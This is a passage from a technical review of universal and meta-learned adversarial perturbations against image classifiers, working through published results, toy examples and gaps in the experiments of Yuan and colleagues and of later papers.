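The singular vector matches the original algorithm when both use 64 images, but both are weak. A relative length of 4% is roughly the usual budget of 10/255. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, random vectors of that length fooled CaffeNet on about 10% of images, so the results in the first three rows may be little better than noise. With 10,000 images and the same relative length, the original algorithm fooled VGG-16 on 90.3% of unseen images and VGG-19 on 84.5%. Kamath and colleagues also concede that an attack by Khrulkov and Oseledets, which uses singular vectors of a hidden layer, fools more than 40% of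 images at 10/255 from a sample of 64.

Computing the singular vector from 128 or 1,024 images gave about the same fooling rates as 64, so 64 images are enough to find the shared direction, and the direction itself is weak. This is likely because the construction uses each image only once, without any perturbation. The learning methods of 2017 and later add the current perturbation to the image and recompute the direction from there. If networks were linear near each image, recomputing would change nothing, so the gap between roughly 12% for the singular vector and 85–90% for the learned perturbations suggests that networks are far from linear along universal perturbations.

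Kamath and colleagues plot the singular values for a CIFAR-10 network and find that they fall quickly for all three attacks, so image-specific perturbations evidently overlap far more than random vectors would. The paper does not report λ, but the low fooling rates suggest that no single direction holds most of an average perturbation.

### Boundaries that bend the same way

The overlap has a geometric explanation. The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so it shows which way the boundary faces near that image. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* reports that the singular values of these perpendiculars, collected from many images, also fell much faster than those of random vectors. A random vector of length 2,000 from the space spanned by the first 100 singular directions fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of other images, compared with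 10% for random noise and 85% for a learned perturbation.

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) examines whether flat boundaries that face similar ways could account for the 85%. It proves that if the boundary near each image is flat, and the perpendiculars to these boundaries all lie close to a space of m dimensions, then some direction fools most images at a length that grows with √m. Random noise must be far longer, because its length grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. For a linear classifier, m is at most the number of classes minus one. For deep networks, m is usually much larger, and the predicted perturbation is too long to explain the ones attackers find in practice.

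Their second model lets the boundary curve. A boundary has positive curvature in some direction if it bends towards the image, so that moving sideways eventually crosses it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove that if many images share directions in which their boundaries bend this way, a random vector from those directions fools most of the images, even if the perpendiculars to their boundaries don't agree. The required length of the vector shrinks as the curvature grows.

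They tested this on LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10. Using 100 images, they averaged the second-derivative matrices that describe the boundary's curvature and kept the most positively curved directions. Random vectors from the space these directions span fooled nearly 85% of unseen images, at a fifth of the length random noise needs to fool most images. The original algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images. Vectors from the space of perpendiculars to the boundary fooled a smaller share. The original algorithm's universal perturbations also lay in strongly curved directions, although the algorithm isn't designed to find them. The boundaries were almost flat in random directions.

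Later work supports the link. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) found that positively curved directions are largely common across images, and *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that most of the energy of universal perturbations lies in such directions. The 2020 review cautions that a curved boundary isn't always easier to attack than a flat one, and that the connection is a pattern observed in neural networks.

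### One pattern per class

A perturbation shared by all images of one class is intermediate between one made for a single image and one made for all images. *A Method for Computing Class-Wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Gupta, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) starts from an image-specific attack and reaches a class-wise perturbation in two steps, which shows what is lost at each step. The image-specific baseline treats the network as linear around the image and pushes the image towards the nearest competing class. On VGG-16 with a budget of 10/255, it fooled the network on 99.43% of ImageNet images.

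In the first step they replaced the nearest competing class with the average of all the others, and the fooling rate slipped to 96.23%. This perturbation still depends on the image, because the network behaves differently around each one. In the second step they removed the network's activation functions, the non-linear operations between its layers, and replaced maximum pooling with average pooling. What remains is a single matrix U with one row uᵢ per class, and the perturbation for class j is

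δⱼ = ε · sign( average of uᵢ over the other classes − uⱼ )

This perturbation depends only on the class, takes seconds to compute and requires no images. It fooled VGG-16 on 46.00% of images, compared with 8–10% for random noise. The choice of competing class therefore mattered little compared with the dependence on the image, although some of the 50-point drop must come from attacking a distorted copy of the network. The fooling rate was below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37.

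Learning the class patterns from data gives a better idea of how much an attack gains from using one perturbation per class. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) learned one universal perturbation for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. It cut accuracy from 94.9% to 20.9%, but the effect was uneven, and accuracy on birds did not fall. When they learned a separate perturbation for each class, accuracy was about 10% or lower in every class.

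To use a class-wise pattern, the attacker has to know the image's class. Benz and colleagues therefore conclude that these patterns can't serve as an attack, and use them only to train more robust networks. That seems too strict when the attacker can run the model, since one forward pass gives a predicted label that is usually correct. Gupta and colleagues point out that an attacker can also add one class's pattern to every image, without knowing any labels, so that the model stops predicting that class.

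A different measurement suggests that restricting a perturbation to one class recovers little of what makes image-specific perturbations distinctive. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, perturbed images towards randomly chosen labels, gave the images those labels, and trained a new network on them. Only the perturbations linked the images to their new labels, so the network's accuracy on ordinary images measures how much useful signal the perturbations carry. The data set had ten broad classes, so guessing gives 10%.

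| Images sharing one perturbation | Accuracy of the new network |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% |
| 2 | 57.1% |
| 16 | 34.3% |
| 256 | 19.1% |

In a separate run, perturbations learned from images of all classes gave 23.2%, those learned from a single class 23.9%, and those learned from a single subclass, such as one breed of dog, 27.1%. The experiment measures how much information a perturbation contains, not directly how strong it is as an attack. Still, most of the signal was gone once 16 images shared a pattern.

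Adversarial training removes much of the vulnerability that images share. Gupta and colleagues collected FGSM perturbations for a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Random vectors from the space of the first five singular directions fooled the ordinary network on 36% of images on average, but an adversarially trained one on only 1.7%. On CIFAR-10, Benz and colleagues found that a universal perturbation lowered the accuracy of a PGD-trained ResNet-18 from 83.8% to 82.6%. At the same budget, image-specific PGD lowered the accuracy of the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues by about 40 points. So on robust networks, almost all of the attack's effect has to come from the adaptation step.

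### One step when the gradient is constant

Image A has gradient (3, 2, −1, 1). If the attacker starts from the shared pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) and takes one gradient-sign step, the step direction is (1, 1, −1, 1).

| Start | Step size | Before clipping | After clipping to budget 1 | Rise in A's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pattern | none | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 5 |
| Shared pattern | 1 | (2, 2, 0, 2) | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 6 |
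| Shared pattern | 2 | (3, 3, −1, 3) | (1, 1, −1, 1) | 7 |
| Zero (FGSM) | 1 | (1, 1, −1, 1) | (1, 1, −1, 1) | 7 |

The third entry of the shared pattern has the wrong sign for A, and only the step of size 2 fully reverses it. After that step, the result no longer depends on the shared pattern. It is the same perturbation that FGSM finds from zero, also with one gradient evaluation.

An implementation that omits clipping would appear to do much better. The unclipped step of size 1 gives (2, 2, 0, 2), which raises A's loss by 6 + 4 + 0 + 2 = 12. But the largest entry of this perturbation is 2, twice the budget, and FGSM with a budget of 2 would raise the loss by 14.

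A random start is no better in this model. If each entry starts at a uniformly random value between −1 and 1, a step of size 1 raises the loss by 5.25 on average. Wong and colleagues recommend a step of 1.25 times the budget for training, which brings the average increase to about 6.0.

The result doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM is optimal whenever the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. It reaches the largest possible rise in the loss, ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. An attack from a shared start can at best match that, however well the attacker learned the start and however many steps follow. FGSM is still optimal if the gradient changes only in size, because the step uses only its signs.

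This argument assumes that the attacker can read the gradient. An attacker who sees only predicted labels has to search for a good direction, so a start that already points partly along the gradient's signs shortens the search, even in a linear model. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) proves that, when the boundary is flat, such a start is closer to the boundary on average than a random one.

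### Where a shared start can help

For an attacker with gradients, a shared start can beat FGSM only if the gradient's signs at the shifted image differ from those at the original image and are a better guide. A small invented example shows how this can happen. Let the loss rise by

δ₁ − 0.5δ₂ + 2δ₁δ₂ − δ₃

with a budget of 1. The product term means that moving the first two values together raises the loss more than either one does alone. At the original image the gradient is (1, −0.5, −1), so FGSM moves the two values in opposite directions and gains only 0.5. The shared pattern (1, 1, 1) gains 1.5 without any adaptation. At the shifted image the gradient is (3, 1.5, −1), and a step of size 2 from there gives (1, 1, −1), which gains 3.5, the largest rise the budget allows. The start supplied the joint movement of the first two values, which the gradient at the original image pointed away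 from, and the step corrected the third.

Experiments with random starts suggest that real networks have such interactions. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an attack by Tramèr and colleagues that uses part of the budget for a random step and the rest for a gradient-sign step. In a linear model, this attack would achieve on average half of FGSM's gain if the random step took half the budget. In their tests, however, it was stronger than plain one-step attacks on every model, including those without adversarial training. The gradient a short way from the image must have been more useful than the gradient at the image itself, by enough to make up for the budget lost to the random step.

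Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the change in gradient direction as the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a randomly shifted copy. A cosine of 1 means the direction has not changed, and 0 means the two gradients are unrelated. They followed a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as it trained against FGSM with a budget of 8/255. For the first twenty or so passes over the data, PGD's average loss was never more than 1.05 times FGSM's, so a learned start could improve on FGSM very little. Then the network abruptly lost its robustness to PGD. Within one pass, the cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, and accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. A one-step attack from zero is nearly useless against that network, but a start at a more informative point could in principle make a large difference.

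An attacker can't infer how robust a network is from the cosine alone. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, measured the cosine between gradients at successive PGD steps for small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The adversarially trained networks had similar cosines but substantially different accuracy under attack.

Neither study measured the cosine that matters most here, between the gradient at an image and the gradient after adding a universal perturbation. It may well be lower than the cosine for random shifts. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that boundaries are almost flat in random directions and strongly curved along universal perturbations. Curvature is a change in gradient, so if the loss inside the budget behaves like the boundary, adding a universal perturbation changes the gradient a lot. This is an inference from their findings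 about the boundary, and the new gradient could be a worse guide than the old one.

The other possible reason is that the cross-entropy gradient becomes very small when the network is confident in the correct class. Li, Yang and colleagues, in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbation by Adversarial Example*, note that it can vanish, though they don't measure how often. A small gradient does no harm by itself, because FGSM uses only the signs. But once the probability of the correct class is within about 0.00000003 of 1, 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, and the part of the gradient that lowers the correct class's score disappears. A shared start that makes the network less confident would restore that part before the adaptation step.

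An attacker can get the same benefit as a learned start with less computation by changing the loss. Li and colleagues use the network's raw score for the class, whose gradient does not shrink as confidence grows. If a learned start beats FGSM on cross-entropy but only ties with FGSM on the raw score, its advantage came from compensating for cross-entropy's shrinking gradient, and the attacker did not need to learn it.

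## Meta Adversarial Perturbations, a shared start for one-step attacks

The methods for learning a universal perturbation all look for the pattern that does the most damage when the attacker adds it unchanged. An attacker who plans to take one more step needs the pattern that does the most damage after that step, which may be a different one. In *Meta Adversarial Perturbations*, Yuan, Chen and Yu (2021) tried to learn the pattern that works best after the step, using meta-learning, which trains something to perform well after a short adaptation. On seven image classifiers, one gradient step from their pattern left accuracy 16 percentage points lower on average than FGSM did.

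### Training for the result after a step

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the method that Yuan and colleagues borrowed. It is known as MAML, and it looks for starting weights from which a neural network learns a new task quickly. A task might be to tell five kinds of object apart after seeing one labelled picture of each. For each of many training tasks, MAML takes a gradient step from the starting weights θ, using a few examples:

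θ′ = θ − α ∇L₁(θ)

This is the inner update, where L₁ is the loss on those examples and α is the step size. MAML then computes a second loss, L₂, for the adapted weights θ′ on new examples from the same task. The outer update changes θ, the weights before adaptation, to lower L₂(θ′) summed over the tasks.

An invented example with a single weight θ shows how a starting point with low loss can differ from one that leads to low loss after one step. Task A has the loss θ² and task B has the loss ½(θ − 3)². The inner step size is ½, and each task uses the same loss for its inner and outer updates.

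| Start | A before | B before | Average before | A after | B after | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| θ = 3 | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The start θ = 1 has the lowest average loss before adaptation. But one step solves task A exactly from any start, so the best start for one-step adaptation is the optimum for task B. An ordinary universal perturbation corresponds to θ = 1, and a meta-learned start to θ = 3.

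Finn and colleagues found the same effect in real networks. They trained networks on sine curves with many heights and phases. Ordinary training on all the curves at once gave a network contradictory targets for the same input, and it then failed to fit a new curve from a handful of points. A network with MAML's starting weights could fit one from five points. In a standard test with photographs, the network saw one example of each of five new classes, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. Fine-tuning an ordinarily trained network reached 28.9%, and MAML reached 48.7%.

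#### A gradient through a gradient

To improve θ, MAML has to work out how L₂(θ′) changes when θ changes, and θ′ already contains a gradient. The chain rule gives

gradient for θ = (I − αH) ∇L₂(θ′)

Here I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of L₁ at θ. A program doesn't have to compute H in full, because one extra backward pass computes its product with a vector. In the example, the step for task B goes from θ = 1 to θ′ = 2, where the gradient of the loss is −1. The bracket equals 1 − ½ = ½, so the gradient for θ is −½, and θ should increase.

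A first-order approximation drops the term αH and applies the gradient at θ′ directly to θ. In the example this gives −1 instead of −½, which is the right direction but twice the size. The direction can also be wrong if the inner step overshoots. With α = 1.5, the step for task B goes from 1 to 4, past the best point at 3, and the gradient there is +1. The first-order update would lower θ, away from 3. The full formula multiplies this gradient by 1 − 1.5 = −½, which gives the correct sign.

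With the approximation, Finn and colleagues got 48.07% accuracy on the photographs with one example per class and 63.15% with five, against 48.70% and 63.11% without it. Both differences are well within the margin of error, and network computation ran about a third faster. They suggest that networks of this type are locally almost linear, so their second derivatives are often close to zero. If so, a learned perturbation would have little room to improve on FGSM, which is already optimal wherever the loss is linear in the pixels.

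### From weights to a perturbation

Yuan and colleagues hold the network's weights fixed and learn a perturbation v instead. The inner update adapts v to a batch of images B:

v′ = v + α ∇L(B + v)

L(B + v) is the cross-entropy loss on the batch after the attacker adds v to every image in it. The sign is now plus because the attacker wants to raise the loss. The objective is

maximise over v: Σ L(B′ + v′)

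where B′ is another batch and the sum runs over the batches that training draws. Their algorithm, with D for the set of training images and β for the outer step size, runs as follows:

```
1   v ← random pattern
2   repeat until done:
3       for each batch B of D:
4           g ← gradient of L(B + v) with respect to v
5           v′ ← v + α · g
6           draw another batch B′ from D
7           g′ ← gradient of L(B′ + v′) with respect to v
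8           v ← v + β · g′
9           v ← clip( v, −ε, ε )
10  return v
```

Lines 4 and 5 are the inner update. Lines 6 and 7 measure how much damage the adapted pattern does to other images, and line 8 changes the original, unadapted pattern to increase that damage. Line 9 keeps this starting pattern within the budget. With α = 0, the inner update would do nothing, and the loop would become the ordinary mini-batch method for universal perturbations, apart from the sign step and the cap on the loss.

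Line 7 differentiates with respect to v rather than v′, so it must differentiate through the gradient step that produced v′. The result is (I + αH) ∇L(B′ + v′). Yuan and colleagues note that this takes an additional backward pass and expect their method to benefit from approximations that need less computation. A first-order version would drop αH, compute the plain gradient at v′ in line 7 and apply it to v.

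In the experiments, though, the second-order term was probably zero. Yuan and colleagues write that the inner step was one FGSM update with α = ε = 8/255. If this means that line 5 adds ε · sign(g), a tiny change in v changes no signs unless an entry of g crosses zero. The adapted pattern v′ then changes by the same amount as v, and the factor in front of ∇L(B′ + v′) is I. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also uses the fact that the derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere, to analyse one-step adversarial training.

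The other reading, that line 5 uses the raw gradient, is hard to reconcile with the chosen step size. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an entry of g would have to be 1/8 to move a pixel by one level and 1 to move it by the full budget. Gradients are usually much smaller than that on images the network classifies confidently.

The algorithm that produced the results was most likely a first-order method from the beginning. It takes a full-budget step along the batch's gradient signs, computes a gradient there, and uses that gradient to update v. Liu and colleagues' gradient aggregation, published two years later, also collects gradients at a trial copy of the pattern, but it moves the copy in small steps and keeps it within the budget. A full step of size ε can easily overshoot, and a first-order method has no term to correct for that. Later work on starting points for attacks on many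 targets, such as *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026), deliberately uses a first-order update called Reptile.

### Seven networks and one step

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They learned each pattern from 100 training images, about ten per class, and measured accuracy on the 10,000 test images. All seven networks had ordinary training, with no defence against attacks.

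The baselines were FGSM and a universal perturbation that the original 2017 algorithm computed from the same 100 images. The new attack adds the meta-learned pattern to each image and then takes one FGSM step, so, like FGSM, it uses one gradient evaluation per image. The table shows the percentage accuracy on the test images under each attack.

| Network | No attack | FGSM | Universal, no step | Meta-learned start, one step |
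|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 92.6 | 29.3 | 88.9 | 22.0 |
| VGG19 | 93.7 | 49.4 | 83.3 | 36.1 |
| ResNet18 | 95.3 | 41.4 | 45.8 | 20.3 |
| ResNet50 | 95.4 | 35.7 | 33.5 | 17.4 |
| DenseNet121 | 95.4 | 35.5 | 25.5 | 20.8 |
| SENet | 95.8 | 38.2 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 94.1 | 32.8 | 45.8 | 16.3 |
| Average | 94.6 | 37.5 | 50.8 | 21.5 |

The meta-learned start gave the strongest attack on every network. Its advantage over FGSM was largest on ResNet18, at 21.1 points, and smallest on VGG11, at 7.3 points. VGG19 was the hardest to attack this way and still classified 36.1% of the images correctly.

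The advantage over the better of the two baselines is sometimes much smaller. On DenseNet121, the universal perturbation already left only 25.5% accuracy, and the learned start with its additional gradient evaluation per image lowered that by less than five points. The universal perturbation also beat FGSM on ResNet50 and SENet, which is strange if FGSM is a strong attack, since FGSM computes a gradient for each image and a universal perturbation requires no computation per image. The loss of these undefended networks must curve so much within the budget that the gradient at the original image is a poor guide. A shared start is most likely to help under those conditions, but so is almost any other method that computes the gradient at a different point.

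#### A weak universal perturbation

The universal baseline did very badly on the two VGG networks, leaving them with 88.9% and 83.3% accuracy. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the small training set, since universal perturbations need a lot of data. The ImageNet experiments in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* used 10,000 images.

Their own results on the 100 seen images, which were used to compute the perturbation, point to another cause. Under the universal perturbation, VGG11 still classified 99% of these images correctly and VGG19 classified 98%. A perturbation overfitted to these images would have fooled the networks on them, even if it failed on others, so the optimisation itself must have gone wrong or stopped early.

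A well-computed universal perturbation is far stronger on this data set. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network that Shafahi and colleagues attacked, also at 8/255, the 2017 algorithm left 20.0% accuracy and their mini-batch method left 13.9%. Both methods used 5,000 images and no adaptation. Benz and colleagues cut the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 to 20.9% without adaptation, almost the same as the 20.3% that the meta-learned start reached on ResNet18 with an adaptation step for every image.

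These figures don't prove that the adaptation step is useless, because the networks were trained separately and the number of training images differs. An attacker with only 100 images might still do best with the meta-learned pattern. But the experiment doesn't show how well the mini-batch method, which was three years old by then, would have done with the same 100 images.

### The comparisons that are missing

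The new attack differs from FGSM by having a start, and from the universal perturbation by having both a different training objective and an additional step. To find out which difference matters, one would have to combine each start with each treatment. For ResNet18, the published accuracies fill three of the seven relevant cells besides the clean accuracy:

| Start | No step | One step |
|---|---|---|
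| Zero (the original image) | 95.3% | 41.4% |
| Random pattern | not reported | not reported |
| Ordinary universal perturbation | 45.8% | not reported |
| Meta-learned pattern | not reported | 20.3% |

The most important missing comparison is an ordinary universal perturbation followed by one step. If this also reached about 20%, the meta-learning would have contributed nothing, and any reasonable shared pattern would do. A random start followed by one step would show whether the attacker needs to learn a pattern. This is a plausible rival, since Tramèr and colleagues found that a random start beat plain one-step attacks on every model they tested. Testing the meta-learned pattern without the step would show how much damage the pattern does alone.

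Yuan and colleagues also varied the number of training images on ResNet18. A pattern learned from only ten images lowered accuracy by around 15 points more than FGSM did, compared with 21 points more for a pattern learned from 100. They take this as evidence that the patterns generalise remarkably well. It could equally mean that the exact pattern matters little and most of the gain comes from moving away from the original image before computing the gradient. Either explanation would produce the same curve, but comparing the patterns with a random start would distinguish them.

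#### Multi-step attacks and robust networks

The learned start was meant to avoid the many steps of an iterative attack, but the experiments include no iterative attack. On undefended CIFAR-10 networks at this budget, PGD with ten or twenty steps usually drives accuracy close to zero, so 20% is still far from the worst case. It would be more useful to know how many PGD steps match the learned start plus one step. If two are enough, the learned start saves one gradient evaluation per image.

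On the 10,000 test images, that would save 10,000 evaluations. Each pass of the learning algorithm over 100 images takes about 200 evaluations, half for the inner update and half for the outer one, so 50 passes would cancel the saving. The offline computation is probably small with so few training images, which is an attraction of the method, but it can't be calculated because Yuan and colleagues don't give the number of passes. They also don't give the outer step size β.

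They also did not test a network trained to resist attacks. Mądry and colleagues had already warned that "FGSM-only evaluations are not fully reliable". On their robust CIFAR-10 network, twenty-step PGD lowered accuracy only about ten points more than FGSM did, so one step from a learned start could beat FGSM by more than that only if it also beat twenty-step PGD. Benz and colleagues found that universal perturbations alone barely affect such networks.

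Gains of 16 points on undefended networks therefore can't carry over to that robust network, and people who measure robustness mostly care about robust networks. Yuan and colleagues list tests on robust networks and faster adversarial training as future work. Pan et al. (2024), in *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, later worked on faster adversarial training, using ordinary universal perturbations to start one-step training.

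### A batch in training, one image in the test

The attack in the training objective also differs from the one that Yuan and colleagues test. In lines 4 and 5, the inner update averages the gradients of the images in B, and every image in the other batch then receives the same adapted pattern v′. In the test, each image gets its own gradient step, and they evaluate the attack on that same image.

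The batch step in training and the single-image step at test time can go in different directions. The previous section's two images had the gradients (3, 2, −1, 1) and (3, −1, 2, 1). A batch step follows the signs of their average, (1, 1, 1, 1), while the test step for the first image follows (1, 1, −1, 1). The training objective therefore prepares v for the batch step, which cannot correct the entries where an image's gradient sign differs from that of the average. Correcting those entries is the main benefit of adapting to a single image.

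MAML doesn't have this problem in its original setting. Its inner and outer examples come from the same task, and a new task at test time also comes with several examples to adapt to. Here B and B′ are both random draws from the same 100 images, so no separate tasks exist to adapt to. An objective that matches the test would treat every image as a task of its own:

maximise over v: Σ L( xᵢ + clip( v + ε · sign(∇L(xᵢ + v)), −ε, ε ) )

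The sum runs over the training images xᵢ, and each image appears in both the inner and the outer step. This would need no extra gradient evaluations, because a backward pass already computes a separate gradient for each image in the batch before the program averages them.

Yuan and colleagues don't state their batch sizes. With one image per batch and B′ = B, their objective would be the matching one, apart from clipping. With larger batches, it is closer to learning a universal perturbation with a look-ahead step. Their batch objective fits a different problem, in which an attacker gets a few images from a new source and wants a universal perturbation for the rest. *Learning to Generate Image Source-Agnostic Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhao et al., 2022) applied MAML to that problem.

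The mismatch weakens the explanation for the measured accuracies, since the pattern worked with a kind of step that its training never included, but the accuracies themselves are still valid. It is also another reason to suspect that an ordinary universal perturbation would be about as good a starting point.

### Whether the adapted pattern stays within the budget

Line 9 of the algorithm clips the start v, but neither the formula for v′ nor any line of the algorithm clips the adapted pattern. For the test, Yuan and colleagues refer to the FGSM formula, which adds ε · sign(∇L) without clipping. FGSM doesn't need clipping because a single step from the original image can't exceed the budget, but a step from a start that already uses the budget can. With a budget of 8 levels, a pixel of 120 that the start raises to 128 could rise to 136, which is 16 levels from the original.

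Attackers normally clip in this situation. Zhang and colleagues, for example, include a projection back into the allowed range in their formula for the one-step attack from a random start. Yuan and colleagues define ε as the largest allowable change and include such a projection in their formula for multi-step attacks, so they may well have clipped in the test too. Their text doesn't make clear whether they did, and the paper links to no code that would show it.

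The comparison with FGSM is fair only if the attack clips its total perturbation to 8/255. Without clipping, the attack could change a pixel by up to 16/255, while FGSM could change it by only 8/255. In a linear model, a shared start can at best tie with FGSM when both have the same limit. Without clipping, any start that raises the loss would appear to win, because the step adds FGSM's full gain to the gain from the start.

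The accuracies aren't enough to tell whether the attack was clipped. Undefended networks are far from linear, so either a clipped or an unclipped attack could plausibly reduce ResNet18's accuracy to 20%. The largest pixel change in the finished images and the accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 16/255 would settle the question.

Even if the test did clip, the algorithm as written learns from unclipped patterns. During training v′ can reach twice the budget, and v is then the best start for an attack that exceeds the budget. The matching objective above clips inside the loss to avoid this.

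### Patterns from another network

Yuan and colleagues next used the pattern learned on each network as the starting point for attacks on the other six. Each row of the table gives one network's test accuracy under attack, in per cent. The first column of numbers is for FGSM, as a comparison, and each of the other columns is for the network that supplied the pattern.

| Under attack | FGSM, no start | From VGG11 | From VGG19 | From ResNet18 | From ResNet50 | From DenseNet121 | From SENet | From MobileNetV2 |
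|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 29.3 | 22.0 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 23.6 | 23.1 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| VGG19 | 49.4 | 37.2 | 36.1 | 33.6 | 35.6 | 32.7 | 34.9 | 35.3 |
| ResNet18 | 41.4 | 24.9 | 24.5 | 20.3 | 23.0 | 21.3 | 23.7 | 22.2 |
| ResNet50 | 35.7 | 19.6 | 18.3 | 17.1 | 17.4 | 16.1 | 17.5 | 16.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 35.5 | 24.2 | 22.0 | 21.6 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.7 |
| SENet | 38.2 | 20.5 | 19.2 | 18.3 | 19.3 | 18.1 | 17.6 | 18.0 |
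| MobileNetV2 | 32.8 | 20.2 | 18.3 | 17.8 | 18.1 | 16.9 | 17.5 | 16.3 |

Every pattern gave a stronger attack than FGSM on every network, and the source of the pattern made little difference. On any one network, accuracies under the seven patterns differed by less than five points. A network's own pattern was the best start for only four of the seven networks. On VGG19, for example, accuracy was 32.7% with the pattern from DenseNet121 and 36.1% with VGG19's own.

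Yuan and colleagues conclude that the patterns are "model-agnostic", but the adaptation step in all of these attacks uses the gradient of the network under attack, so the attacker must have its weights. They don't report a transfer attack, which would normally compute both the pattern and the step on a substitute network, or how much damage the patterns alone do on other networks. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about attackers who can't read the target's gradients.

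It does support a more modest use. Someone who tests many networks and has the weights of all of them could learn one pattern, for example from DenseNet121, and use it as the starting point for attacks on every network. They would then need to do the offline computation only once, and could also reuse the pattern on new networks that resemble these seven.

Universal perturbations from the 2017 algorithm lose much of their strength on other networks, as the ImageNet experiments showed, while meta perturbations lose almost none. Perhaps the learning finds a weakness that all seven networks share. Or the step on the target network may produce most of the effect and need only some sizeable displacement to start from, in which case any pattern would appear to transfer well. An additional column for an ordinary universal perturbation or a random pattern would have distinguished between these explanations.

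### Later tests

No replication of these experiments seems to have appeared since 2021. The closest follow-up is *Boosting Black-Box Adversarial Attacks with Meta Learning* (Fu, Sun and Wang, 2022), which applied the idea to attacks without access to the target's gradients. Fu, Sun and Wang learned a pattern on four CIFAR-10 networks whose weights they could read and added it to images. They then attacked a fifth network, estimating gradients from its outputs, to make it assign one particular wrong class. Their algorithm applies the gradient at v′ to v, which makes it a first-order method. They learned from 1,000 images, using 600 in the inner batch and all 1,000 in the outer batch, so the outer batch included every image in the inner one.

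Unlike Yuan and colleagues, Fu and colleagues also tested a random start. With at most 600 queries per image, the attack without a start succeeded on 85% to 98% of images, depending on the network. A random start raised this by at most about three percentage points, while the learned start raised it by one to eleven. The learned start also needed 33% to 57% fewer queries on average than the random one. When Fu and colleagues learned the pattern from animal images and attacked images of vehicles, the learned start again succeeded more often than the random one on all five networks, and the random start did worse than no start on three of them.

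This is the best available evidence that the learned pattern does more than move the starting point away from the original image, but it applies only loosely to the 2021 results. A random pattern carries no information about the target class, so it is a weaker baseline in a targeted attack than in an untargeted one. The learned-start attack also used momentum to speed up the search, and Fu and colleagues don't make clear whether the random-start runs did too. Neither paper tests an ordinary universal perturbation as the start, which is the most important comparison for judging the meta-learning.

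## A learned optimiser for universal perturbations from a few images

An attacker with only a few images from a new source may want one perturbation that fools the network on all later images from that source. Zhao et al. studied this problem by adapting a perturbation to four images at a time, whereas Yuan and colleagues adapted theirs to a single image. Zhao et al. also learned a rule for updating the perturbation, instead of learning a pattern to start from. On two small data sets, the learned rule needed about a third fewer steps than a learned start.

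### Why fooling the seen images is not enough

Each task in their setup has a network to attack, a few seen images and a few unseen images of the same classes. The direct way to compute a perturbation θ for a task is to minimise, over its seen images,

f(θ) = Σ ℓ(x + θ, y) + λ‖θ‖₁

The attack loss ℓ, which Carlini and Wagner introduced, is zero once the network gives the image a wrong label. The attacker wants to lower this loss, so the updates go down the gradient. The term ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixel values, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty replaces a budget, so no single pixel has a fixed limit.

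In a warm-up experiment, Zhao et al. ran PGD on this objective for 1,000 CIFAR-10 tasks of four images each. The perturbations fooled the network on 100% of the seen images but on fewer than 30% of the unseen ones. Four images are very few for this purpose, as *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) treats even 500 ImageNet images as limited data.

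The objective makes this failure likely. Once the network mislabels all four seen images, ℓ is zero for each of them, and only the penalty has a gradient. The penalty then shrinks θ until it barely fools the four. If one perturbation fools the four seen images and 30% of all others, and a slightly larger one fools the same four and 90% of all others, the smaller one has the lower objective, because ℓ is computed only on the seen images and is zero for both.

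The loss on unseen images does separate the two. The attacker can measure it while learning from earlier tasks, but not at test time, when only the four seen images are available. Zhao et al. therefore use the two-level objective of MAML. The inner level adapts θ to a task's seen images, and the outer level changes whatever the tasks share to lower f on each task's unseen images. MAML fits this problem better than the one-step attack of Yuan and colleagues, because every task here has its own images and classes to adapt to.

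### A start fits only one image size

In MAML, the tasks share a starting perturbation. MNIST and CIFAR-10 tasks can't share one because an MNIST image has 784 values (28 by 28 greyscale pixels) and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Their outer gradients can't be averaged for the same reason.

An attacker could get around this by stretching the MNIST pattern to 32 by 32 pixels and copying it into all three colours. Zhao et al. didn't test that, and it would probably work badly, since there is no obvious reason why a pattern that suits a network trained on handwritten digits would suit one trained on photographs. As a fallback, they learn a separate start for each source, which they call ensemble MAML, but this gives the attacker no start to use on a third source.

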